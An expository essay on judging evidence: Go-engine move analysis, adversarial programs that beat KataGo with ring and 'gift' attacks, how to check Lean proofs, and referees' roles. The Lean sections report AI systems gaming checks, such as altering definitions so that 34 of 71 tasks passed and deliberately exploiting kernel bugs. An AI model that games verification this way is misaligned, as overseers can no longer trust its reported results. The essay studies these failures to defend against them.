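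The other four games of the match don't help, since they did not contain this position. To test the move with game results, researchers would have to return to the position just before it and play many games from there. AlphaGo's side would begin with move 37 in half of them and with the best alternative in the other half. The same program should play both sides in every game, with the same amount of computing time. It would also need some randomness in its choices to avoid repeating the same game. The difference between the two win rates would measure the value of the move for players of that strength.

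Comparing two moves by game results takes many games if the moves are close in value. Distinguishing an 80% chance of winning from a 75% chance takes about 1,100 games with each move, at the usual significance threshold and 80% power. Distinguishing 80% from 78% takes about 6,500 with each. The choice of comparison move also matters, because almost any sensible move would look good next to a blunder.

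Press and Golubev did something similar on a very small scale. They compared AlphaGo's move 37 with the three alternatives that KataGo ranked highest, following each with an eight-move continuation. Three features from a list their own method had generated were present on the board after AlphaGo's move but not after the alternatives. This comparison helps people understand what the move achieved, but it doesn't test whether the move was best, because one short continuation can't show how often a move leads to a win.

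A quicker check is to analyze the moves with a stronger program from different developers. Early open-source programs of this kind were poorly suited to the task because they estimated only the probability of winning. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional Go games, explains that this probability can swing sharply when the score is close. KataGo also estimates the final margin in points, so an analyst can see roughly how many points a move gained or lost.

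AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played another exchange of moves first and then the same move as AlphaGo. This is much better evidence for the move than AlphaGo's win, because it concerns the move itself and comes from a program that had no part in the match. It also suggests that the commentators' first reaction was wrong, although AlphaGo may have played the move slightly too early.

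KataGo's analysis is still a judgment rather than an outcome, so its value depends on KataGo's record, which is excellent but not perfect. The thesis *Analyzing KataGo* tested the program in endgame positions against software that could calculate perfect play, and it succeeded in 90.8% of them. Mid-game positions are harder to check because no software can solve them. KataGo also learned mainly by playing against itself, a method AlphaGo's developers had also used, so the two programs may share some mistakes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that move 37 was good much more strongly than the claim that it was the best move.

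Human players' later choices are another kind of evidence. In *AI Finds A Way*, Silver says that top players now study opening sequences discovered by AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, and that these have become standard in professional games. Professionals have strong reasons to drop a sequence that loses, so its continued use over many games suggests that it works. This evidence applies to those sequences and not to move 37.

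### Results against one opponent may not carry over to another

Elo ratings represent each player's strength as a single number, which implies that a player who beats strong opponents should beat weak ones even more easily. Flick and colleagues found an exception when they played their three versions of Stockfish against one another. The strongest scored 93.8% against the middle version, which won all 200 of its games against the weakest. The strongest should therefore have had a near-perfect score against the weakest, but it scored only 93.9% and lost 18 of 400 games. The researchers could not determine why.

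*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, a Go AI. During training, the program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy to predict its replies. The program won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead, and 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 possible continuations before each move, far more than it needs to play better than any human.

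The attacking program is weak at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). It beats KataGo mainly by letting it build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. In one annotated game on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% only 25 moves before it lost the ring, though a person who had played Go for a few months might have seen the threat.

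KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of these positions to its training. By May 2023 the original attack no longer worked, winning none of 400 games against the new version when KataGo examined about 600 continuations before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against later versions. They also tried a stronger defense of their own, alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds.

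| Version of KataGo | Attack | Continuations examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on examples | Original ring attack | 600 | 0% |
| December 2023, more examples | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more examples | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more examples | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
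| After nine rounds of attack and defense | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

The "gift" attack tricks KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevents it from recapturing. The other new attacks are variations on the ring, with different shapes and sizes. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognize particular rings rather than the general danger. Tseng and colleagues also tried a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the weakness comes from training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

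The defenses helped somewhat, since attackers won less often when KataGo had more time to search, and some of the new attacks took considerably more computing power to train. But the attacker that won 81% of its games against the most heavily defended version was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version.

These losses refute the claim that KataGo will beat any player weaker than a professional, but not the narrower claim that it plays better than human professionals in ordinary games, which thousands of results support. Human experts have learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help during the game. A professional who objected in 2021 that KataGo might have an exploitable weakness would have been right, although its match record contained no sign of one.

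An expert's warning that a clever opponent could exploit a strategy deserves attention even when the strategy has won every match so far. More matches against the same opponents cannot show whether the expert is right. Anyone who plans to rely on the strategy should give an independent team access to the system and ask them to find a way to beat it. If the team fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. The defended KataGo of December 2023 never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker with 8% of the computing power used for the defense, and the retrained attacker won 92% of its games.

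## Checking a machine-verified proof

A machine-checked proof can come closer to certainty than any match record, because a proof covers every case and a computer can check each step, whereas a program that has won every game so far may still lose to the next opponent. But people use the phrase "checked in Lean" for several different things, some of them much weaker than they sound. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions for telling them apart. The first is about what the formal statement means, and the other three are about whether the code proves it.

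### How a proof assistant works

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They begin with the formal statement, `∀ a b : ℕ, Even a → Even b → Even (a + b)`, which means that for all natural numbers a and b, if a and b are both even, then a + b is even. The definition of "Even" comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, and that authors can use any of them in a new proof.

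On paper, the proof is that if a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). In Lean, the author writes short commands, such as one that rearranges a sum, and the software expands them into a complete series of basic logical steps. The kernel then checks every step. That software is large and may contain mistakes, and the author may be careless or dishonest, but the kernel should reject any faulty steps that result. In principle, a reader who understands the statement and trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the author or the rest of the software.

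Until recently, people wrote most of this code by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI system had generated in 11 days.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles because Lean only requires it to be meaningful.

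An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, since nobody will be able to prove a false statement. Suppose the author repairs the Fermat statement by requiring a, b and c to be greater than zero, but types "less than" by mistake. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement no longer rules out anything, and a one-line proof will pass. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a real example from kinetic theory, the physics of large numbers of particles. A human reviewer noticed that Lean had accepted a statement that held only because the class of functions it referred to contained nothing but the zero function.

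The order of the words can matter too. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examines a Lean project in which the original paper's theorem required a single constant that worked in every case, but the Lean version allowed a different constant for each case. This is like replacing "there is a height that nobody exceeds" with "for each person, there is a height that they do not exceed", which would be true however tall people were.

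A Lean expert can usually check a short statement quickly, but its meaning may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups and has one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter for the statement's meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

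He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence against some errors. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were so loose that it added extra groups to the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of error.

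Sometimes the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. This happened with about 38 of the 290 results (roughly one in eight) that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, not that Lean had checked their main theorems.

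An AI system that has to produce a passing proof can also change a definition to make the task easier. If it defines "even" so that every number counts as even, it can prove that any sequence consists of even numbers. Gusev and Bernal Neira, citing *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, report that 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition in one swarm, a large group of AI agents doing research together. One swarm isn't enough to establish how common the problem is, but it shows that a large share of results can be affected.

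### Tools for judging the statement

One way to test a new definition is to try to prove familiar facts about it. If a faulty definition of "even" makes every number even, an attempt to prove that 7 is not even will fail. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, built this test into Theo, a system that translates research papers into Lean. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a definition is wrong, since the fact may be hard to prove, but it is a reason to try another version.

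Theo also has two AI models compare each formal statement with the original. Each model does this twice, once using the code and once using a translation of the code back into ordinary language. The system first deletes the code's comments, because a comment describing what the code is supposed to mean could mislead the models. Human experts judged Theo's translations of seven research papers to be faithful.

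*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately AI models judge whether a formal statement is faithful to the original claim. It tested six models on 197 examples from 18 Lean projects, giving them the original claim, the formal statement and the definitions behind it. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of mismatches it caught with the share of its objections that were correct, was 0.844. These figures imply that it caught 92 of the 110 unfaithful statements and wrongly objected to 16 of the 87 faithful ones.

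The model's approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5. If seven in eight statements in a collection are faithful, approval raises the probability that a statement is faithful to about 97%. That is useful for sorting a large collection but too low for a major theorem. The true accuracy may also be different, because GPT-6 Astra wrote the first version of the answer key and a human annotator decided only the cases it was unsure about. Any mistake the two OpenAI models share would count as correct.

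Venturim and colleagues developed LeanTrail, a tool that looks for each of a paper's definitions and theorems in the code. An AI model judges whether the statements match. Ordinary software separately checks whether the proof is complete, so a mistake by the model can't make an unproved theorem look proved. On 98 items from three projects, LeanTrail assigned the right status to 91.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. About half of the items were missing from the code, which was easy to detect, so these averages overstate the tool's accuracy on difficult cases.

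GPT-6 Sol never overstated what the code covered, but it recognized only 52% of the items that the code fully covered, often because it treated harmless differences, such as a rounded number, as mismatches. Gemini recognized 86% of them, but 18% of the items it reported as fully covered were not. GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are safer for someone deciding whether to accept a proof, because they lead only to an unnecessary check by a person. However, only 23 of the items were partial matches, so its true rate of false acceptances on such items could be as high as 12%, even though it made none here. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm that an item is fully covered before relying on it.

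### Does the code compile?

Compiling the code means running it through Lean, which reports an error if a step fails. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage unfamiliar code can do. His machine ran out of memory, and he told the company he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. He compiled it after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

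Lean code can compile even when part of the proof is missing, because the placeholder "sorry" lets authors leave a step unproved while they work on something else. It produces a warning but not an error. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on this placeholder.

The remedy is to have Lean list every axiom, or unproved assumption, that the theorem depends on, including those used in earlier steps. The list will include the placeholder if any part of the proof uses it. A complete proof should normally depend on no more than the three standard axioms that Mathlib uses. The list will not reveal a shortcut in a definition, because such a shortcut changes what the theorem means without adding an assumption.

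Extra axioms are sometimes legitimate. Theo can assume results that a paper cites from earlier work, and it did so for five of the seven papers that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested. The conclusion then depends on those results being true and on Theo having stated them correctly, so someone has to check each one.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean is also a programming language, and a dishonest author can write code that changes how Lean interprets a statement. A trivial theorem could then look like a famous one. For high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, Lean's reference manual recommends the following procedure:

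1. Someone other than the prover writes the intended statement in a separate file, known as the challenge, on a computer they trust.
2. A tool called comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data, leaving behind any code that could interfere with the check.
3. Outside the sandbox, comparator confirms that the exported theorem is identical to the one in the challenge, and the kernel checks the proof again.

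The challenge should depend only on a library that experts have already reviewed. If it uses the prover's own definitions, comparator can confirm that the code proves the statement built from them, but people still have to check the definitions. Comparator also does not show that a written proof published with the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the written proof and the code do not match in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow.

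### Does the proof exploit a kernel bug?

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 got past the kernel because the kernel mishandled certain definitions. Lean lets users define new types of mathematical object, and the kernel converts some complicated definitions into simpler ones before checking them. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the conversion dropped any unused part of a definition, so the kernel did not check it. Someone could put an invalid expression in an unused part and use it to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug made it possible to "prove" anything.

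Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel, but the Collatz code sent its definition directly to the kernel. Comparator would not have helped, according to Lean's release notes (2026), because it used the same faulty kernel. But comparator was safe from another kernel bug, which a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and which was fixed six days earlier. According to Lean's notes on that bug (2026), exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents.

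The usual protection is to check the proof with a second kernel written by different people. One such kernel, nanoda, did not have the Lean bug, but the Collatz proof passed an old version of nanoda by exploiting a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. An honest author would be very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs by accident, but an AI system that searches for bugs can combine them deliberately. Multiplying the two kernels' error rates would therefore greatly understate the risk. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because it had copied that part of Lean's design.

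Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he points out that storing complete proofs for them to check takes a lot of memory. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contains a partial answer. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the ones he found. These bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from false theorems that anyone had put forward, but they show that a second kernel can detect errors the first one misses.

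A formally verified checker gives stronger protection because it comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one such checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under the supervision of Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Its proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there are objects in set theory for which they all hold. A contradiction cannot hold for any objects, so con-leche can never accept one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof and answers the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent.

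The guarantee still assumes that the set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt, and that Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof correctly. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a bug. To reduce that last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A proof that passes both checkers is unlikely to have passed because of a bug in either language's software.

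Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. This suggests that kernel bugs are a less pressing danger than changed definitions, which are easier to produce and which no kernel can detect. Checking with several kernels is still worthwhile, since the effort is small compared with the harm of accepting a false theorem. Since October 2026, Lean has included a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs the official kernel and four others.

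### The Riemann hypothesis, question by question

Alpöge released no readable paper with his 17 million lines of Lean. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities answered Buzzard's four questions within a day.

The first was the easiest, because Mathlib already contained a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Under that statement, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is a negative even number or 1. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have always excluded. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there and the statement excludes that point.

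Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. He also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib they used was identical to the official one, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function.

For the third, the community wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a separately written tool in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly the statement in that file. The proof used only the three standard axioms.

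Several kernels then accepted the exported proof. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on a large computer, and con-leche took just over three. Earlier, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its definitions. That result is not evidence for or against the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted it, and the communities' certificate lists con-ron among the checkers they used.

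Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Rubinstein describes his in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic's AI therefore helped both to find the proof and to check it. This would be a concern if people had to trust Claude's account of the results, but Sutherland and Rubinstein published their files or scripts, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude.

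On November 25, a team at Anthropic released a proof of the same theorems in only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels he tried accepted it. Since it is a rewrite of Alpöge's proof, it isn't independent evidence that the mathematical ideas are right. But it makes a kernel bug an even less plausible explanation, because the bug would also have to affect a version more than 200 times shorter.

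The most important remaining expert judgment was the earlier vetting of Mathlib's statement, and there was good reason to trust it. The statement is one line long, the people who vetted it could not have tailored it to this proof, and the zeta function it uses had already passed the kind of test that Theo uses. For example, Mathlib contains a proof that the function's value at 2 is π²/6, the correct value. Experts also had to decide that the challenge file, the comparison tools and the choice of kernels were adequate, but others can examine and repeat that work.

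A proof of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems, might take much longer to certify. Stating the conjecture requires definitions that Mathlib does not yet have, and a proposed Lean version relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. If an AI system produced a proof tomorrow, the kernels might accept it within hours, but experts would still have to check those lines before anyone knew what it proved. They could avoid most of that delay by vetting the statements of major open problems now.

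## What referees add to a machine-verified proof

The Riemann proof passed its formal checks within a day, before any referee had read it. If a referee rejected such a proof, whoever had to choose between the two verdicts should first find out why the referee objected. The referee may think the theorem is false, may have found a mistake in the paper that accompanies the code, or may think the result isn't worth publishing. A formal check is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it can leave the written argument untested and doesn't show whether the result is worth having.

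### When someone says the theorem is wrong

In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, Singal (2026) describes a critic who announced a potentially fatal flaw in the Riemann proof on the day of its release. Two days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, the critic was still arguing that the code did not prove the hypothesis. By then, social media accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers had spread the criticism.

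In a dispute like this, readers should trust the formal check over the critic unless the critic can show a fault in something the check depends on, such as the formal statement, the axioms or the kernels. An objection to a step in the middle of the proof is not enough, because several kernels checked every step.

A referee's general doubt should count for little here, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one in ten proofs of this kind is correct and a referee's rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.44, as in the earlier example of AI outputs. Suppose a full set of formal checks passes every correct proof and one wrong proof in 10,000. If a proof passes the checks and the referee rejects it, the odds that it is correct are 1/9 × 10,000 × 0.44, or about 490 to 1. The one-in-10,000 rate is a guess, but even if the checks passed one wrong proof in 100, the odds would still be about 5 to 1.

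### How reliable refereeing is

In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The proof combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005. Hales also organized a team that finished a formal proof in 2014. According to Hales, it took 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines of code.

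The formal proof confirmed the panel's belief that the theorem was true. The referees' remaining doubt came from calculations they could not practically check, and formal proof is very good at removing that kind of doubt.

Few papers get 12 referees, and errors do get through. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Hales quotes Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Math Reviews*, as saying that proofs are wrong "half the time". Boas's figure was a remark, not a measurement, and Hales adds that a great many wrong proofs are of true statements. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives two examples of false results in the *Annals*. A 1994 paper gave the wrong answer to a geometry problem in four dimensions, and a 1999 paper gave the right one. The journal also published a paper in 2004 that it retracted only in 2023, although a counterexample to the main result dated from 2006.

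*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides something closer to an error rate. It gives Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers that the journal had published since 2020. Seven of the 50 theorems were false as printed because the paper had left out a condition. Almost all of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem says that a positive quantity is at most a multiple of log ℓ. This fails when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is then zero, but the theorem was meant only for ℓ of at least 2. A specialist would probably supply that condition without noticing, but Lean requires it to be stated.

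By October 2, 2026, outside teams had submitted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems in their corrected form. At least 80% of the theorems are therefore true as the authors intended, and the lack of a formal proof so far is little reason to doubt the other ten. These figures may not apply to the whole journal, because Browning and colleagues started with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean. The formal proofs don't have to follow the published arguments, so they don't show that the referees were right to approve those arguments.

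Experts made mistakes with the formal statements too. The team had carefully reviewed all 50 Lean statements by hand, but AI models then found errors in 11 of them.

A much larger survey, *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025), used an AI system to look for errors in tens of thousands of mathematics papers and flagged between 3.6% and 13.6% of them, depending on the field. It is less useful because it doesn't report how many of the flags were correct, and it gives the rate for one field as both 0% and 6.1%.

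The evidence suggests that the main theorem of a paper in a top journal is usually true, but that small errors in the text are common. A reader who relies on the exact wording of a theorem should check the extreme cases, even if excellent referees have approved it.

### When the paper and the code give different proofs

People often publish a written proof with Lean code and describe the result as "checked in Lean". Bastounis and colleagues show why this can be misleading. They begin with a simple example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

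A user gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1, and asked for it as a Lean proof. The written proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. That factorization is wrong, because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square multiplied by a number that is nonnegative when x ≥ −1. The model used the correct factors in the Lean proof, and the code compiled. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

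A Lean proof can easily differ from the proof in the paper because of how AI systems produce Lean code. The system writes a version of the proof, runs it through Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean tests whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper. If the paper's proof contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth solution of these equations can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. Lemma 8.6 in the paper concerns an auxiliary equation with a known function on one side. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the known function, while the closest results in the Lean code use m + 5. The Lean version is weaker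 because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. The two proofs use different infinite sums, and the one in Lean requires the extra derivative.

Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper's version, not that the version is wrong. The Lean proof reaches the main theorem without the four-derivative bound, so the mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem. But a mathematician who used that bound in other work would be relying on a claim that Lean hasn't checked, so the paper needs refereeing like any other.

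If the Lean proof were translated back into ordinary language, someone would still have to read and check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Their result doesn't show how often translations fail in practice, and human referees face the same ambiguities.

### Errors in papers without a formal proof

An error in a paper is more serious when its theorem has no formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had formalized the main results of only about 42% of the manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Less than a day later, it withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints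 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Their theorems may still be true, but the manuscripts no longer prove them. A sign error in the Navier–Stokes paper would require a correction, but the theorem would still be proved.

Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in Alessandro Maria Masullo's human-written proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis within about eight hours of Vakil posting the 940-page draft. Masullo and Brian Conrad, an early reader, already knew of some scattered gaps, according to a Chinese news report, 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). Masullo had hoped to spend another year fixing them.

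Alpöge's formal proof establishes the Riemann hypothesis, so these problems are no reason to doubt it. But Masullo's draft covers a wider class of functions, and its results for the additional ones depend on its own argument. The draft could also be valuable as a proof that people can read.

AI models can help referees find errors quickly, but a paper may still be wrong when the models find nothing, because they might all miss the same mistake. The New York Times' *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026) reports that journal editors are already complaining about a flood of AI-generated proofs that look plausible but contain errors that are hard to see.

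*Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) proposes requiring mathematicians who obtain a proof from an AI system to supply a formal version. Referees could then spend less time on correctness, though they would still have to check the formal statement and read the paper.

### Significance, explanation and reuse

A formal check doesn't test whether a theorem is interesting, new or properly credited. Joseph Howlett's *Scientific American* article, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports objections to ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. Even if Lean had accepted all ten, specialists would still have had to compare them with earlier work to settle the objections.

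Specialists can also find more in a proof than the theorem it proves. After human experts worked through the AI proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one mathematician told Quanta Magazine that the implications were "staggering". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists follow-up research by other mathematicians, including a paper showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

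Whether others can reuse a machine-verified proof depends on how well it is organized. The company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the mathematicians already formalizing that result found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and continued with their own version.

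*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured part of this problem in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects. Proving a repeated piece once and then reusing it can often shorten a proof. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction in length, compared with 73% for proofs in Mathlib. Leaving out proofs that used automated commands narrowed the gap to 55% against 86%. Intermediate claims, which might help a reader follow an argument, lengthened 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of Mathlib's. Mathlib is a demanding comparison because its contributors write for reuse, but these results support the complaint that AI proofs are often poorly organized.

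### Whether acceptance requires understanding

Some mathematicians and computer scientists are willing to accept a theorem because it has passed a formal check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone fully understood it, provided the code passed independent checks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Practice had already begun to change. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up properly, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back one result because its verification wasn't finished.

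Others think the main work remains undone until people understand the proof. Avigad and colleagues accept that there is little doubt about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem but call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". They argue that knowledge is worth having only once it contributes to understanding. On this view, mathematicians want a proof partly because it may suggest new questions or help solve other problems. Aaronson agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of code and expects extracting the ideas to take years.

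Much of this disagreement is about what it means to accept a proof. Someone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another theorem only needs to know that it is true, so the formal check is enough. Waiting for an explanation would delay hundreds of results that depend on it without making them much more certain. But a journal may reasonably refuse a correct proof that its readers can't learn from. A promise to explain the proof later may not be kept, since there may be less incentive to explain it once everyone accepts the theorem.

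Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2018 rules for the Millennium problems, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or another outlet that the institute approves. At least two years must then pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept the solution. A proof checked in Lean does not meet these conditions by itself. The rules leave open whether "general acceptance" includes accepting a proof that few people understand.

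Journals also have a precedent from around the time of the Kepler review, when the editors of the *Annals* published a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Referees would check the human part as usual. They might not check the computer part line by line, but would examine what the authors had done to prevent errors. For a formal proof, the equivalent would be to examine the statement and the checking procedure, then referee the paper separately.

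| Question | Verdict that should govern | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a formally proved theorem true? | The formal check, once experts have vetted the statement | A fault in the statement or definitions, an unjustified axiom or a kernel bug |
| Is a theorem true if nobody has formalized it? | Referees who have checked the argument | A confirmed error, a counterexample or a formal disproof |
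| Is the written argument sound? | Referees, with help from AI models | A specific error that someone confirms |
| Does the code prove each result in the paper? | Experts who compare the two | A claim in the paper that is missing from the code or weaker there |
| Is the result new and properly credited? | Specialists who know the earlier work | An earlier proof or an uncredited source |
| Is it significant, well explained and reusable? | Referees at first, then the mathematicians who try to use it | Later use or neglect |
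| Should it receive a prize or appear in a journal? | The prize committee or editors, under their own rules | A failure to meet those rules |

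## Testing AI recommendations in experiments and trials

A computer can check a proof, but researchers can only find out whether a new treatment saves lives by giving it to patients and recording how many survive. That takes years and may harm people, so researchers usually put an AI recommendation through faster and safer tests first.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
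| Expert review | Doses known to be dangerous, missing safety rules | Whether an unfamiliar recommendation works |
| Replay on past records | Advice too far from past practice for the records to assess | What would have happened to patients under treatment they didn't receive |
| Laboratory test | A drug that misses its target or poisons animals | Whether the effect carries over to people |
| Silent running beside current practice | Faulty data feeds, constant false alarms | Whether acting on the advice helps |
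| Randomized trial | Differences between patients as the explanation for a large effect | Small effects, rare harms, other hospitals, later versions |

Expert review is most useful when specialists turn their worries into conditions that others can check. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis (life-threatening organ damage caused by infection). They defined four hazards and checked the system against them.

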